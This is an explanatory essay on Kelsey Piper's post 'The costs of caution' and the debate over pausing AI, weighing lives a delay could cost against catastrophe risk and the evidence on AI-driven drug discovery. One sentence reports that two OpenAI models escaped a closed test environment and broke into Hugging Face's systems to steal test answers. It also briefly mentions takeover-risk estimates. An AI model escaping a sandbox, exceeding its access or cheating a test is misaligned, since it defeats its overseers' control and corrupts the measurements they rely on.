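# Kelsey Piper's "The costs of caution" and what slowing AI would forgo

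## What was the 2023 debate on pausing AI, and where did the post enter it?

*The costs of caution* (2023) is a short blog post by the American journalist Kelsey Piper about what the world would lose by slowing down AI development. Piper published it on 1 May 2023, about a month into a public argument over whether AI companies should stop training more powerful systems. She holds that advanced AI could save and improve so many lives that delaying it would do great harm. She would still accept the delay, because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seems too high to her.

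The post appeared on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI that Piper wrote with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra explained in *New blog Planned Obsolescence* (2023) that much of their thinking was either unwritten or in long technical reports, and that they wanted to reach people outside the few online forums that had discussed AI risk for years.

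Four terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the catastrophe Piper fears is mainly one where very capable systems turn out to be misaligned. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training systems more powerful than those that exist, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A slowdown means deliberately developing AI more slowly. People often didn't distinguish between a pause and a slowdown, but Piper wanted a slowdown immediately and a pause later.

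### The open letter

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to cover every important developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and governments were to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly.

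During those months, the labs and independent experts would write common safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The signatories objected that labs were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

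Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the day of release, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and several research scientists at DeepMind, one of the labs the pause would have covered. The early list needs some caution because, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the text leaked before publication and people maliciously added false names. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

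The signatories said almost nothing about what a pause would forgo. They stressed that they did not want to stop AI development in general, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would reap the rewards of the powerful systems it had already created. On that view, six months without a bigger model would forgo very little, but this is true only if most of the rewards come from systems that already exist. Anyone who, like Piper, expects the largest benefits from systems that nobody has trained yet has to count the delay as a loss.

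Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years warning about superhuman AI, thought the letter far too weak. In TIME magazine on the day of its release, he wrote that he had not signed it, although he considered a six-month pause better than nothing. He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die, and that making such a system safe could reasonably take thirty years or more. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every specialised chip sold. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at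 some risk of nuclear war.

He made one tentative concession to medicine. If the decision were his, he might exempt AI that was trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and kept below the level of talking or planning. He would drop this exemption if it complicated the ban at all. The proposed delays ranged from half a year in the letter to several decades in the TIME article, and a longer delay could mean a greater loss to people who are now ill or poor.

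### Piper's doubts about a six-month pause

Piper responded on 30 March, agreeing with the letter's aim but doubting its method. She wrote in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023) that if the decision were hers, she would slow AI development at once and slow it further later. Many people building these systems expected to change the world for ever within three to five years. Piper thought they were probably wrong, but suspected they would succeed given fifteen or twenty. She was far more hopeful about humanity's chances with twenty years to prepare than with five, because the models of 2023 had become good enough for useful experiments on alignment. Researchers could now test when a model deceives, what it is capable of and how to change its behaviour, and a slower pace would give them more time to do this before the next model arrived.

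Piper was unsure whether a six-month pause would help. Because pauses are hard to enforce, she preferred to require an outside audit for dangerous capabilities with each new generation of models. She also feared that the request was too small, since she thought society needed a continuous and eventually more ambitious effort. A single short pause might lead to that effort, or it might mislead people about how much work remained. The least cooperative developers could ignore a voluntary pause. And if the labs resumed after six months with no binding standards in place, the public might conclude that the pause had been for show.

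Her most concrete worry was that a pause could intensify competition. Most labs could not have trained a model larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway, so the letter's pause would have constrained almost no one but OpenAI. Rivals could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI, having lost its lead, might then respond with an even larger training run than it had planned.

Piper cared most about a later pause, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. She wanted developers to stop then for as long as alignment required. She valued a pause in 2023 mainly as preparation for that harder one, and she ended the post unsure whether the letter would help or hurt. Some of the letter's supporters also expected little from the six months. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on a forum copy of Piper's post, thought the letter's main benefit was publicity, because politicians and journalists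 could now discuss AI safety without inviting ridicule.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a stronger objection on Twitter that spring, which another reader quoted at length under the same copy. He argued that a model's capability depends partly on how much computation goes into training it. Normally no company can increase that amount a millionfold in a short period, so models improve in steps. A ban on large training runs would stop this progress while the hardware available for training kept growing. When the ban ended, the largest companies could immediately train far bigger models than anyone had before, and capability would jump. Barnett called this a hardware overhang. A longer ban would lead to a larger jump and give researchers less chance to test safety methods on slightly stronger systems before they had to work on much stronger ones.

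Barnett granted that governments could in theory lift the ban gradually, but he thought this was risky to rely on, because a war, for instance, might push a government into building powerful AI in a hurry. He also expected that fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the ban ended would become a reason to extend it, and that each extension would make the jump larger.

The overhang objection is much weaker against a six-month pause than a six-year one, because little spare hardware can accumulate in half a year. Against a long ban, its strength depends on what the ban covers. Yudkowsky's version, which would close the computing clusters as well as stop training, would leave less of an overhang but require much more of governments.

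Barnett and Piper agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Both feared that a moratorium would erode OpenAI's lead and intensify the race. Barnett also argued that the world can tolerate only so much delay and might do better to save it for systems closer to being dangerous, a view similar to Piper's preference for a pause at the brink. But Piper thought developers were moving much faster and more carelessly than the public interest allowed, while Barnett expected firms to care more about safety as their products grew more capable. He pointed out that GPT-4 was better aligned with its users than GPT-2 because OpenAI had put more work into aligning it.

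### The objection from the sick

The arguments so far were about safety, particularly whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely. Josh Cason objected on Twitter on behalf of people who might die during a pause. In the message that *The costs of caution* quotes, he asked readers to raise a hand if they or someone they loved had a terminal illness, believed AI might enormously speed up medical work, and did not have until Christmas "to wait on your make believe moratorium".

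Cason's objection is a weak case against the letter, because it is hard to see how getting one more generation of language model six months sooner would have saved a patient with less than a year to live. It is a much stronger case against the long slowdown that Piper herself wanted, and she treated it that way. She repeated that development should go a lot slower, but said that Cason's objection deserved "a full airing" and devoted most of her post to making his case in more detail than he had.

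Piper was also correcting people on her own side. In her paraphrase, some advocates of caution were asking why anyone should risk the world for "trivial toys". She names nobody, and the description does not fit the open letter, whose signatories wrote of a flourishing future with AI. But the attitude she describes is inconsistent, because the fear of catastrophe rests on the belief that developers may build minds able to do everything people can do and more, and such minds could also do medical research. If developers will only build chatbots, there is little to gain from AI and little reason to fear extinction.

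Personal loss does not lead everyone to agree with Cason, either. One reader of the post thought about the trade-off while his wife was dying and wrote that he still considered the risks too great, even if slowing AI meant that people like her could not benefit from it.

### Andreessen and the case against any slowing

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, had hopes for AI very like Piper's but reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together on new cures. He lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. He argues that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, had someone not stopped it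 from existing, are "a form of murder".

Piper accepts that slowing AI would lead to deaths, but she weighs them against the chance that going fast kills everyone. Andreessen does not weigh that chance. His manifesto mentions "existential risk" only as one of the names under which, he says, a sixty-year campaign has demoralised society. He traces Frankenstein and the Terminator to the myth of Prometheus, and rejects as deeply immoral the precautionary principle, which says to hold back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. His conclusion follows from the premises he shares with Piper if the danger is negligible, but he does not show in the manifesto that it is. The charge of murder does not show this either, since it would apply equally to a regulator who insists on clinical trials for a drug that turns out to work.

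Marc Andreessen addressed the fear that AI will kill humanity in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his firm, a16z. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely want a restriction, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. He argued that Bootleggers use Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, and he saw this happening in the drive to regulate AI. Piper had a milder form of the same suspicion. She noted that Musk was reportedly building a competitor to OpenAI while calling for a pause that would chiefly restrain OpenAI, though she did not think this fully explained his motive. She saw it as a reason to design rules that burden every developer.

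### What became of the call

The labs did not pause. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many of the people worried about AI risk write, hosted a formal debate on pausing AI. Barnett took part as a critic, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. Barnett later defended speeding AI up for the sake of people now alive.

Employees of the leading AI developers raised the question again on 28 July 2026, when they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They added that society may need the option to buy time, but no company or country can easily slow down alone while its rivals continue. They asked the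 US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world set the speed at which AI research becomes automated.

The statement's signatories ask for the means to slow down, but they do not ask any company to use them yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". Some do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive.

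In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and a day later there were more than 1,200. The larger change since 2023 is the signers' seniority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers had a new reason for alarm because, as Nolan recounts, OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

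These employees' request resembles Piper's position in March 2023, when she cared more about being able to stop near the point where AI replaces human researchers than about stopping immediately. Like her, they begin from the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better. They don't estimate what the people waiting for that future would lose if a delay proved necessary.

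## What does the post argue, step by step?

Piper's post on Planned Obsolescence is an attempt to describe that loss. The main text runs to about 800 words, followed by three footnotes. Piper doesn't number her steps, but her argument comes apart into five premises and a conclusion:

1. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths.
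2. The research that would prevent them is slow largely because too few able people are doing it.
3. AI that matches human researchers would soon lead to hundreds of millions of superhuman ones, where there are now tens of thousands of people.
4. A cure that we might have expected in 2200 could therefore come within years of such AI.
5. The risk of a catastrophe with no recovery is nevertheless too high at present, and more time would reduce it.

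Conclusion: developers should go slowly, even though some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

Piper spends most of the post on the first four premises, which make the case for speed. She covers the fifth in two sentences and a footnote.

### What there is to gain

Besides the daily death toll, Piper mentions the five million families a year who bury a child under five, the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, and the billions more who have far too little money to live as they would like. She also includes the tens of billions of animals on factory farms. Medical research could cure diseases, economic progress could make food, shelter and medicine affordable, and better meat alternatives could let people close the farms.

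Piper's claim that nearly all deaths are preventable is ambitious. Most people who die are old, so the claim holds only if medicine can one day treat ageing itself. She hedges it with "in some sense" and lists stopping ageing among the problems that researchers are already working on.

Her second premise is that there aren't enough of these researchers. She writes that each field has dozens of useful and interesting problems that nobody has taken up because of this shortage. If the shortage is what holds medicine back, a large new supply of researchers would speed it up.

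### Where the hundreds of millions of researchers come from

The third premise combines a claim about how good AI researchers would become with a claim about how many there would be. Piper takes both from Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy and wrote the guest post *Continuous doesn't mean slow* for the blog. Cotra and Piper's summary of it in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence* is that once a lab has AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that if those AIs do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

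In Piper's account, AI first matches human experts at AI research, and the resulting improvements then make it far better than people at everything else. For medical research, she takes this to include having ideas, designing experiments, building new technologies and even navigating bureaucracies.

Davidson had also written a long draft report on the subject. He explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that most of his analysis treats AI capabilities as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Continuous progress can still be very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

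*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from the research group Forethought, studies the last part of this sequence. It finds that the research effort needed to keep AI software improving is probably growing more slowly than the software improves. In the paper's model, if AI improves AI software, progress would therefore keep accelerating and could produce far more advanced systems within months, even without more computing power. The paper examines two obstacles: the fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new system may take months to train. The result supports Davidson's sequence, but it is extrapolated from a model, and nobody had yet observed such an acceleration.

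The number of researchers comes from a calculation about computer chips. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so after training, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Davidson estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run it on 300,000 tasks at once.

To extend this to larger models, he used the Chinchilla scaling law, under which the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size. Training compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Each copy takes only about ten times as much compute to run, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies.

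Davidson worked out the figure for a hypothetical GPT-8 in Planned Obsolescence's *Could AI accelerate economic growth*, a follow-up to Piper's post. The same rule gives the models in between:

| Hypothetical model | Size (GPT-4 = 1) | Computing power for training (GPT-4 = 1) | Tasks at once on the training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 300,000 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 100 | 3 million |
| GPT-6 | 100 | 10,000 | 30 million |
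| GPT-7 | 1,000 | 1 million | 300 million |
| GPT-8 | 10,000 | 100 million | 3 billion |

Apart from GPT-4, these names refer to steps in size, not products. The GPT-6 Astra that Friar (2026) described for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach* shares only a name with the GPT-6 of 2023 forecasts.

Piper cites the GPT-6 figure, tens of millions of tasks, in her first footnote. She reaches hundreds of millions by expecting superhuman AI to need more training than GPT-6, which would leave developers with enough chips to run many more copies. One step up in size from GPT-6 would be enough to reach that total, but the table counts every copy the chips could run, and Piper assigns hundreds of millions to medicine alone. In her second footnote, other AIs improve the AIs that do medical research, while still others design and build hardware. The scale of GPT-8 would leave room for all of this, since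 a tenth of three billion copies is 300 million.

Piper's multiplication is correct. Replacing 10,000 to 90,000 human researchers with 100 million AI researchers is an increase of about 1,100 to 10,000 times, so "more than a thousand times as much effort" is at the cautious end of her range. The number of human researchers is the weaker part of the comparison. Davidson puts the world's research and development workforce at about 20 million, so "tens of thousands" makes sense only as a count of the leading people in medicine, though Piper does specify "top biomedical researchers."

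Davidson's own best guess was a more than hundredfold increase for innovation as a whole. He counted three billion copies as nine billion workers, because an AI can work 24 hours a day while a person works about eight. If two billion of those workers went into innovation, they would already be a hundred times the present workforce, before allowing for their greater skill and speed. This is the safer of the two figures because it starts from everyone who does research.

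### From researchers to cures

Piper's fourth premise is a conditional claim that anyone who thought we might cure cancer in 2200 "ought to expect there's a good chance" of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do human research work. She doesn't say when such AI will arrive, and the claim doesn't apply to someone who believes that no amount of research will ever cure cancer.

The premise also requires much less than a thousandfold increase in speed. The year 2200 is 177 years after 2023, so a cure within ten years would require research to go about eighteen times as fast. Davidson's economic history offers a rough comparison. He guesses that the world puts about a thousand times as much effort into research as it did two thousand years ago. Over that time, annual economic growth has risen from below 0.1% to about 3%, or at least thirtyfold. If a thousand times the effort made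 medicine advance thirty times as fast, 177 years of progress would take about six years.

That comparison is rough, because the thousandfold figure is a guess and economic growth is a poor measure of medical progress. But Piper's conclusion about cancer would hold even if each additional researcher achieved much less than the one before.

Piper suspects that even a world with plenty of talent is too modest a picture of advanced AI. She compares it to picturing electricity as plenty of torchlight, which leaves out washing machines, aeroplanes and everything else that electricity made possible. She expects AI that makes humans obsolete, if it goes well, to bring the 24th century "crashing down on the 21st".

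The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Davidson quotes, used the same example to argue for modest expectations, because even electricity took decades to make a huge difference. Davidson agreed about GPT-4, which he expected to raise productivity without permanently speeding up growth, but he disagreed about AI that can do research, because it would speed up the invention of everything else. Piper and Caplan can both be right about electricity, but Caplan's point matters more to people in Cason's position, who are dying now and can benefit only from what arrives soon.

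### What a delay would cost in lives

Piper gives the number of deaths per day, 150,000, but doesn't calculate totals for longer periods. At that rate, about 55 million people die each year, and about 27 million in six months.

These figures are an upper limit on the deaths a delay could cause. A six-month delay would cause 27 million deaths only if AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived. If cures came gradually, a delay would cause fewer deaths at first and more in later years. If AI eventually prevented only a tenth of deaths, a six-month delay would cause about 2.7 million. Medical progress that would have happened anyway reduces the total further. But the calculation counts only human deaths, not the poverty and animal suffering that Piper also wants to end.

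The open letter's six-month pause might have delayed AGI by less than six months. The signatories asked labs only to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so engineers would have gone on improving chips, and researchers could have tested better algorithms on smaller models. Davidson wrote on Planned Obsolescence that efficiency was roughly doubling every year for AI algorithms and every two to three years for AI chips. At those rates, a lab that waited six months could have got about 1.6 times as much from a training run of the same cost.

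The labs could therefore have made up some of the lost time once they resumed, though probably not all of it, since some lessons come only from training the largest models. Barnett feared this same catching up as a hardware overhang. Because of it, a short pause does less for safety and also less harm to the sick.

The death toll applies much more directly to the pause Piper cared about most, which would come when the next model was powerful enough to make humans obsolete. If developers were about to have AI that could do medical research and held it back, each month of waiting would delay its cures by about a month. She wanted that pause to last as long as alignment required. If that took ten years, the upper limit would be about 550 million deaths.

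### Why Piper would still go slowly

Piper answers that the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe "seems too high", and that it is worth going slowly to understand what we are building and be more sure of getting it right. She does not estimate the probability of catastrophe, say how long the slowdown should last, or formally compare the lives at stake on each side. Davidson, whose estimates her case for the benefits depends on, did estimate the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, he put the chance that AI takes over by 2070 at close to 20%, up from a little above 10% a year earlier.

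An anonymous reader of the forum copy wanted Piper to stress that the costs of caution, though large, are small compared with the risks. The reader wrote that the formal way to show this would be a cost-benefit analysis that includes the long-term future, perhaps with various discount rates for future lives. That analysis would need estimates of how long the delay lasts, how many lives AI would otherwise save in each year of it, and how much the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe, but Piper's figures bear only on the number of lives.

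Piper explains in her third footnote that her judgement that the risk is too high assumes we don't make much progress on building such systems safely. Her main hope is that people will slow down and work out how to do it right, and she is optimistic if they give themselves a lot more time. She would also welcome a delay that nobody chose, such as one that happened because powerful AI was very hard to develop.

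The footnote makes Piper's conclusion depend on how people use the extra time. If a slowdown produced no progress on safety, people would die because of the delay and the danger would be unchanged. But if researchers learned to build superhuman AI safely, her reason for waiting would no longer apply, and the first four premises would favour speed. She is therefore arguing for temporary caution, not that nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

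She also says what her own family could lose from the delay. Since she was fifteen she has hoped that science would move fast enough for her grandparents to see their great-great-grandchildren marry. They are now in their nineties, and hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. Her story answers Cason, who had told the advocates of a moratorium to "have a heart", though it adds no evidence about risk. It also shows how much she is conceding, because in March she had been far more hopeful about a world with twenty years to prepare than one with five, and her grandparents are very unlikely to live another twenty.

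Piper closes by responding to the claim that AI systems are trivial toys. She argues that hopes and fears about AI both depend on the possibility of minds that match people at everything and then surpass them. But that possibility alone doesn't settle how large the benefits or the danger will be. The fear also requires that developers fail to control what they build, and the hope requires that discoveries reach patients, so Andreessen could share Piper's hopes and still dismiss the danger.

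One reader commented under the forum copy of the Planned Obsolescence post that the danger might come from large language models and the medical advances from other kinds of AI, in which case developers could be cautious with the first without delaying the second. The reader conceded that a language model might automate medical research, which is much like what Piper has in mind. Another reader thought AI biologists would be extremely dangerous too, because a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language could threaten civilisation. If so, even the narrow biological AI that Yudkowsky was tempted to exempt from his ban would not be a safe way to get the cures early.

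## Would advanced AI bring cures as fast as the post supposes?

Piper's case for speed rests on her second premise, that medicine is slow because too few able people work on it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Planned Obsolescence post replied that the bottleneck is often something other than the number of researchers, so hundreds of millions of AI researchers would greatly speed up medicine but with diminishing returns. Scientists came up with the Covid vaccine in almost no time, but testing it on people, making it and distributing it took years. The commenter still expected a massive boost from AI, though perhaps not a jump forward of a century.

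Another reader accepted these bottlenecks but thought cures could still come far sooner. If AGI arrived in 2035 and a cancer cure then needed some years of trials and manufacturing, patients could have it in 2040 instead of 2200. AGI might also shorten the wait by finding ways to verify drugs so reliably that regulators would no longer require human trials. To illustrate how production could speed up, the reader imagined 100 million highly competent people working remotely on the Covid vaccine. They could have planned the best use of every American factory and transport route, guided workers in real time, and recruited and trained more.

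This answers the objection as the Covid example presents it, because a few years of trials is short compared with 160 years. The reader's best argument is for the step about production, where they name specific tasks that are mostly planning and communication. Similar tasks take up much of a clinical trial. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), says that the largest costs are in late-stage trials, where companies must negotiate with hundreds or thousands of sites, enrol patients and monitor data. He fears that companies will use AI there only for easier tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for regulators. AI that could do all of a trial manager's office work could presumably do more than these.

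The reader only conjectures that AI could make human trials unnecessary, and doesn't explain how. Some companies already simulate trials on computers, but according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), they do this to make human studies more likely to succeed.

The 2040 date also depends on the unstated assumption that AGI would have a working cure ready to test almost as soon as it arrived. Most drugs that enter trials fail. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, which tests safety in 20 to 100 people; about 33% pass Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works; and 25–30% pass Phase 3, which tests it in up to 3,000 people. At these rates, about one drug in sixteen passes all three phases, after roughly two to seven years of trials.

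AI researchers could test many candidates side by side. But if they had to learn from one drug's failure in patients before designing the next, each round would add years. Five rounds of five years each would bring the cure in 2060, which is still 140 years early but too late for anyone who is dying now.

### Could medicine advance without general AI?

Other readers questioned whether the world has to choose between cures and caution. One argued for a middle ground between going all in on AGI and stopping AI development, and thought people could cure cancer without AGI. Another suggested stopping AGI and using biotechnology to raise human intelligence instead, but admitted this would take much longer.

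The best evidence for specialised AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, researchers had taken about fifty years to work out half of them. Emilia Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) argues that money should go to tools like AlphaFold and not to superintelligence. Javorsky is a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 open letter, so her medical argument also supports her employer's case for restraint.

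An anonymous forum reader replied that many of the hoped-for benefits require AGI or superintelligence, so slowing work on the language models that may lead there would delay those benefits. The reader still favoured caution and thought existing AI could do a lot of good in the meantime.

In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a different reason to doubt specialised tools. They argue that the main barrier lies largely outside medical research, because the world economy is too small to support transformative new medicine. If they are right, better protein models would not remove that barrier, and doing so would take AI that could do most kinds of work.

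Specialised AI could therefore keep some of the benefits Piper describes, but probably not the sudden jump. The AI researchers she imagines would design experiments and deal with bureaucracies, which AlphaFold cannot do. Specialised AI can also be dangerous, as the reader who feared systems skilled with viral genomes pointed out. A policy that slowed general AI but not medical AI would still need to separate tools that read scans or schedule trials from tools that could help someone design a virus.

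### Who would receive the cures?

A self-described layperson on the forum asked why the corporations that own advanced AI would care for the poor and sick. The commenter argued that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, but the people who have them cannot pay for treatment. They added that companies might use AGI to extend rich people's lives slightly before using it to help the poorest.

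Piper's examples include families who lose a young child. When a child dies of something that doctors already know how to prevent or cure, a shortage of researchers is not the cause, which weakens the link between such examples and her proposed remedy. Piper also expects economic growth to make medicine affordable, which could help these families. Whether growth reaches them depends on who owns the AI and how governments tax and spend, which she doesn't discuss.

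Even in rich countries, some promising drugs never reach patients. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still cannot get it, which she attributes to the poor economics of antibiotics. Marcus's *F cancer* quotes her explanation that doctors must use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, which limits sales. More researchers would not solve that problem, though Javorsky thinks AI could lower the cost of trials enough to make some unprofitable drugs worth developing.

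### The missing measurements

Javorsky mainly argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds medicine back. She cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet annual drug approvals hardly rose. When her father had oesophageal cancer in 2011, the five-year survival rate was 20%, and fourteen years later it was 21.9%.

These figures suggest that publishing more papers does little for patients by itself. They are weaker evidence about what better researchers could do, since more papers are not the same as better ideas. Javorsky also overstates the stagnation when she calls cancer mortality largely flat. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s.

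She is more convincing about data and time. A chess program has all the rules and soon gets the result of each game, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body. By her count, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate and 97% of cures in mice fail in people, so an AI system trained on the published literature would also learn the literature's errors. She also thinks the Covid vaccine is a misleading example for optimists. Covid runs its course in about two weeks, whereas many chronic diseases take decades, and a trial cannot show whether a drug prevents an outcome until that outcome has had time to occur.

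Transformer reported that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers cannot follow the same tumour cells as they evolve. In the same reporting, Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, said that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. He also said that robots still struggle with laboratory work that requires many small decisions, so a large population of AI researchers might not have enough lab workers to run its experiments.

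Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug discovery into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and showing that the drug helps patients (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). AI has made its most visible progress on making drugs. Companies can now design molecules well, but often aim them at the wrong mechanism. In 2024, about a quarter of all pairings of a drug with a biological target involved just 37 targets.

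Bender and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that David Shaywitz also helped write, reaches a similar conclusion. They modelled equal improvements at different stages of drug development and found that raising the success rate in patients, especially around Phase 2, was most valuable. Much AI work instead concerns the earlier search for molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Earlier advances such as genetic engineering, genomics and automated screening were important, but none clearly raised the overall productivity of drug research.

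A superhuman research workforce could still help with these problems. Javorsky's own remedies include tracking the health of large populations, growing better models from human tissue and finding early signs that predict later illness, all of which would employ many researchers. The missing data are therefore a weaker objection to Piper's AI, which could design studies to fill the gaps, than to an AI that looks for cures only in the existing literature. Piper's AI would still have to wait for the results of those studies.

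### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known case for fast progress in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Javorsky quotes his prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Emma Pierson, in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, writes that Amodei thought this could cut cancer deaths by 95%. He expected the tenfold speed-up even though he listed slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the limits on what intelligence can do.

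A tenfold speedup is too slow for the forum reader's example. At ten times the present speed, the 165 years of progress between 2035 and 2200 would take until about 2052 rather than 2040. Amodei can expect enormous gains against cancer within a decade only because he thinks ordinary research would achieve them this century.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Transformer discusses, Amodei predicts that AI will produce more and better drugs. He wants regulators to move the best candidates through approval faster and to be less sceptical of treatments that work very well. Trial statistics partly support him. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that is twice as effective needs about a quarter as many.

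Transformer reports that Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that it takes no less time to prove that a better drug works. Researchers who want to know whether patients survive for five years have to wait five years, however promising the drug is. She and Amodei both want trials to use earlier signs of success, such as a chemical marker in the blood. But researchers first have to show that the marker predicts survival, and the data for that come from trials that run at today's speed. Shaywitz, who once worked on such markers at the drug company Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of evidence before it would drop a drug because of a marker, and regulators ask for more.

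Amodei concedes that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He tweeted that most people now find talk of AI curing cancer "deceptive".

### Results from drug trials

By October 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Three candidates have reached Phase 3:

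| Drug and condition | Trial | Patients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Phase 3, finished | Nearly 3,000 | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% after 16 weeks, against 11–13% on placebo |
| Rentosertib, for scarring of the lungs | Phase 2a, finished | 71 | After 12 weeks, lung capacity up 98.4 ml on the top dose and down 20.3 ml on placebo |
| Rentosertib, for scarring of the lungs | Phase 3, began September 2026 | About 320 | Expected October 2029 |
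| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, under way | 786 planned in each | Expected late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it also beat an approved rival in a direct comparison. But its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and aimed at a target that was already known. Nimbus's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib is a purer test of AI drug discovery, because generative AI supplied both its target and its molecule, but a trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks is too small to settle whether it works.

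Zasocitinib also shows a limit to Amodei's hope that excellent drugs could pass through trials quickly. A few dozen patients would have been enough to detect a difference as large as 70% against 12%. Takeda, the company developing the drug, tested it on thousands partly because a small trial would miss rare harms. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the regulator's decision.

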